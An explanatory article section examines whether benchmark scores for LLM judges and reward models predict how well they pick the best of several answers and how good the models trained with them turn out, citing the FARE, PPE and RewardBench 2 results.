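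The choice of generator seems to have a limited effect on the overall ranking of judges. In the J4R study, Xu and colleagues tested 18 judges without formatting problems on JudgeBench, ReasoningJudgeBench and three parts of PPE, all scored by consistent accuracy. These are the rank correlations calculated from the average scores:

| Benchmarks compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| PPE and ReasoningJudgeBench | 0.91 |
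| JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench | 0.88 |
| PPE and JudgeBench | 0.75 |

The two benchmarks with GPT-4o's answers don't agree with each other more than either agrees with PPE, which suggests that the generator doesn't have a large effect on the ranking. However, the benchmarks also differ in subject matter, and JudgeBench's small size makes its ranking less precise.

### Does the score predict which judge picks better answers?

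*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) introduced JETTS, a benchmark that tests, among other things, how well judges choose among several answers from one model. In the FARE study, Xu and colleagues used it to have three models choose among ten answers to each question. They paired six datasets, all mathematics or code, with each of four models that generated the answers, for 24 combinations.

The last column of the table, calculated from the published results, is the average gain over the single answer the generator gives when it always writes the most likely output. A critique is an explanation written before the verdict.

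| Judge | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench | PPE, correctness | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-20B, with critique | 64.29% | 57.05% | 74.4% | 8.4 |
| FARE-20B, verdict only | 62.00% | 55.23% | 68.9% | 8.7 |
| FARE-8B, verdict only | 60.00% | 52.60% | 64.9% | 2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B, with critique | 59.43% | 50.51% | 71.7% | 4.1 |

When FARE-8B and FARE-20B give only a verdict, their scores differ by two points (seven pairs) on JudgeBench and by less than three points on ReasoningJudgeBench. Yet the gain from FARE-20B's choices was more than three times the gain from FARE-8B's. FARE-20B's choices improved the results in all 24 combinations, while FARE-8B's made them worse in five.

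PPE correctly ranks FARE-8B last, but it ranks gpt-oss-20B above the verdict-only FARE-20B, which helped twice as much. Neither the GPT-4o pairs nor the weaker models' pairs predict the size of the benefit, and three models are too few to show which kind of pair predicts the order better.

The two FARE models were also trained on questions from the training split of MATH, one of the six datasets, and on answers from two of the four generators. This may explain part of any lead they have over gpt-oss-20B, but not the gap between the two FARE models. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B's single answers were right 24.7% of the time, and a perfect judge would have raised this to 53.5%. FARE-20B raised it to 50.8%, and FARE-8B to only 35.7%.

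A modest difference in accuracy between judges on pairs can grow when they choose from many answers, because a good answer may have to win several comparisons. Suppose one of eight answers is correct and the judge runs a knockout tournament, so the correct answer must win three rounds. A judge that is right in 80% of these comparisons picks the correct answer 51% of the time (0.8³), and one that is right in 90% picks it 73% of the time (0.9³).

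The benefit also depends on which model wrote the answers. FARE-8B achieved 23% of the possible gain with Llama-3.1-8B's answers but only 11% to 15% with those of the three larger models. FARE-20B achieved 64% with Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 46% to 53% with the others. A test that uses answers only from small models could therefore make a judge look more useful than it would be with stronger ones. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* reports a similar problem. Its results broadly agree with those of a benchmark for reward models, but an 8B judge improved the chosen answers much less than a 70B judge, a difference the reward-model benchmark had not shown.

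Studies of reward models report more favorable results. Malik and colleagues tested over 100 reward models and report a strong correlation between scores on RewardBench 2 and results when the reward model picks the best of several answers. Liu and colleagues found that reward models with higher RM-Bench scores also picked better answers from Tulu-2-13B on HumanEval (code) and MATH (mathematics). But RM-Bench takes its code and mathematics questions from the same two datasets, the kind of overlap that Malik and colleagues tried to avoid.

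Judges with higher benchmark scores can also make better choices on tasks that have no answer key. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), a new training method improved a judge's benchmark scores, and the judge then picked winners in knockout tournaments among eight pieces of creative writing. Its winners beat a set of reference responses 7.6 percentage points more often than the winners picked by a judge trained with standard reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the comparisons with the reference responses, so the gain may partly reflect preferences that it shares with the newly trained judge.

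*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), by contrast, found that for models that score answers about images, benchmark accuracy did not predict how much a model improved the choice of answer across eight tests. In one case, where the generator's most common answer was wrong on 32% of the questions, a smaller scoring model beat majority voting by 10.8 points, while a larger one with a higher benchmark score beat it by 7.2. The paper concludes that the benefit depends on the set of answers available. For example, no judge can choose a correct answer if all the answers are wrong.

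These conflicting results are consistent if a benchmark best predicts a judge's performance in use when its answers resemble those the judge will see. A developer who plans to use a judge with a particular model could test this by sampling that model's answers to questions with known results and measuring how often the judge picks a correct one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) recommends checking the judge's choices among answers to the same question, because a good overall score may come mostly from differences between questions. Comparing pairs of answers to the same question avoids this problem, but doesn't show how well a judge chooses among ten answers at once.

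### Does it predict results in training?

Evidence about training is scarcer because each reward model or judge needs its own training run. For PPE, Frick and colleagues trained versions of one language model with different reward models, then put the trained versions on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers from anonymous models. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models.

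They suggest that benchmarks with artificially inserted errors don't represent the answers a reward model receives in training. To come closer, they drew 32 samples per question, since picking the best of 32 answers shifts a model's output about as far as a common training method does. On the code questions, many reward models chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model overrates. Testing on single pairs can hide this failure.

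Malik and colleagues also found that benchmark scores predict training results less well than they predict how well a reward model chooses among answers. Training with reward models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good language models. Results could also drop sharply when the reward model and the model being trained came from different model lines, so the highest-scoring reward model was not always the best choice.

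Skywork-Reward-V2, which leads the RewardBench 2 ranking, is a possible example. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used it to score answers for training data and found that the resulting models were significantly worse. The paper then switched to a judge built on Qwen 3 235B, although its benchmark score was lower. These findings come from early experiments, and the paper gives no figures. The cause could be a mismatch between models, the way the paper used the scores, or the contamination that Land and Bikel suspect.

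A judge used in training also has to distinguish among several answers, not just between one correct and one incorrect answer. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) proposes measuring how often a judge gives equal rewards to answers in the same group. If six of eight answers receive 0.8, one receives 0.6 and one receives 0, 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied, and the model in training learns nothing from the differences between the answers in those pairs. Accuracy on a benchmark where the judge must choose one answer does not measure how often the judge would give tied rewards.

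The FARE training experiment is weak evidence about benchmarks made of pairs, because the judge only compared each answer with a reference answer. VerifyBench is the closer match because it tests that task. On its hard part, FARE-20B scored 85.1% and FARE-8B scored 78.4%. The models trained with them ranked in the same order, at 45.2% and about 43.1%.
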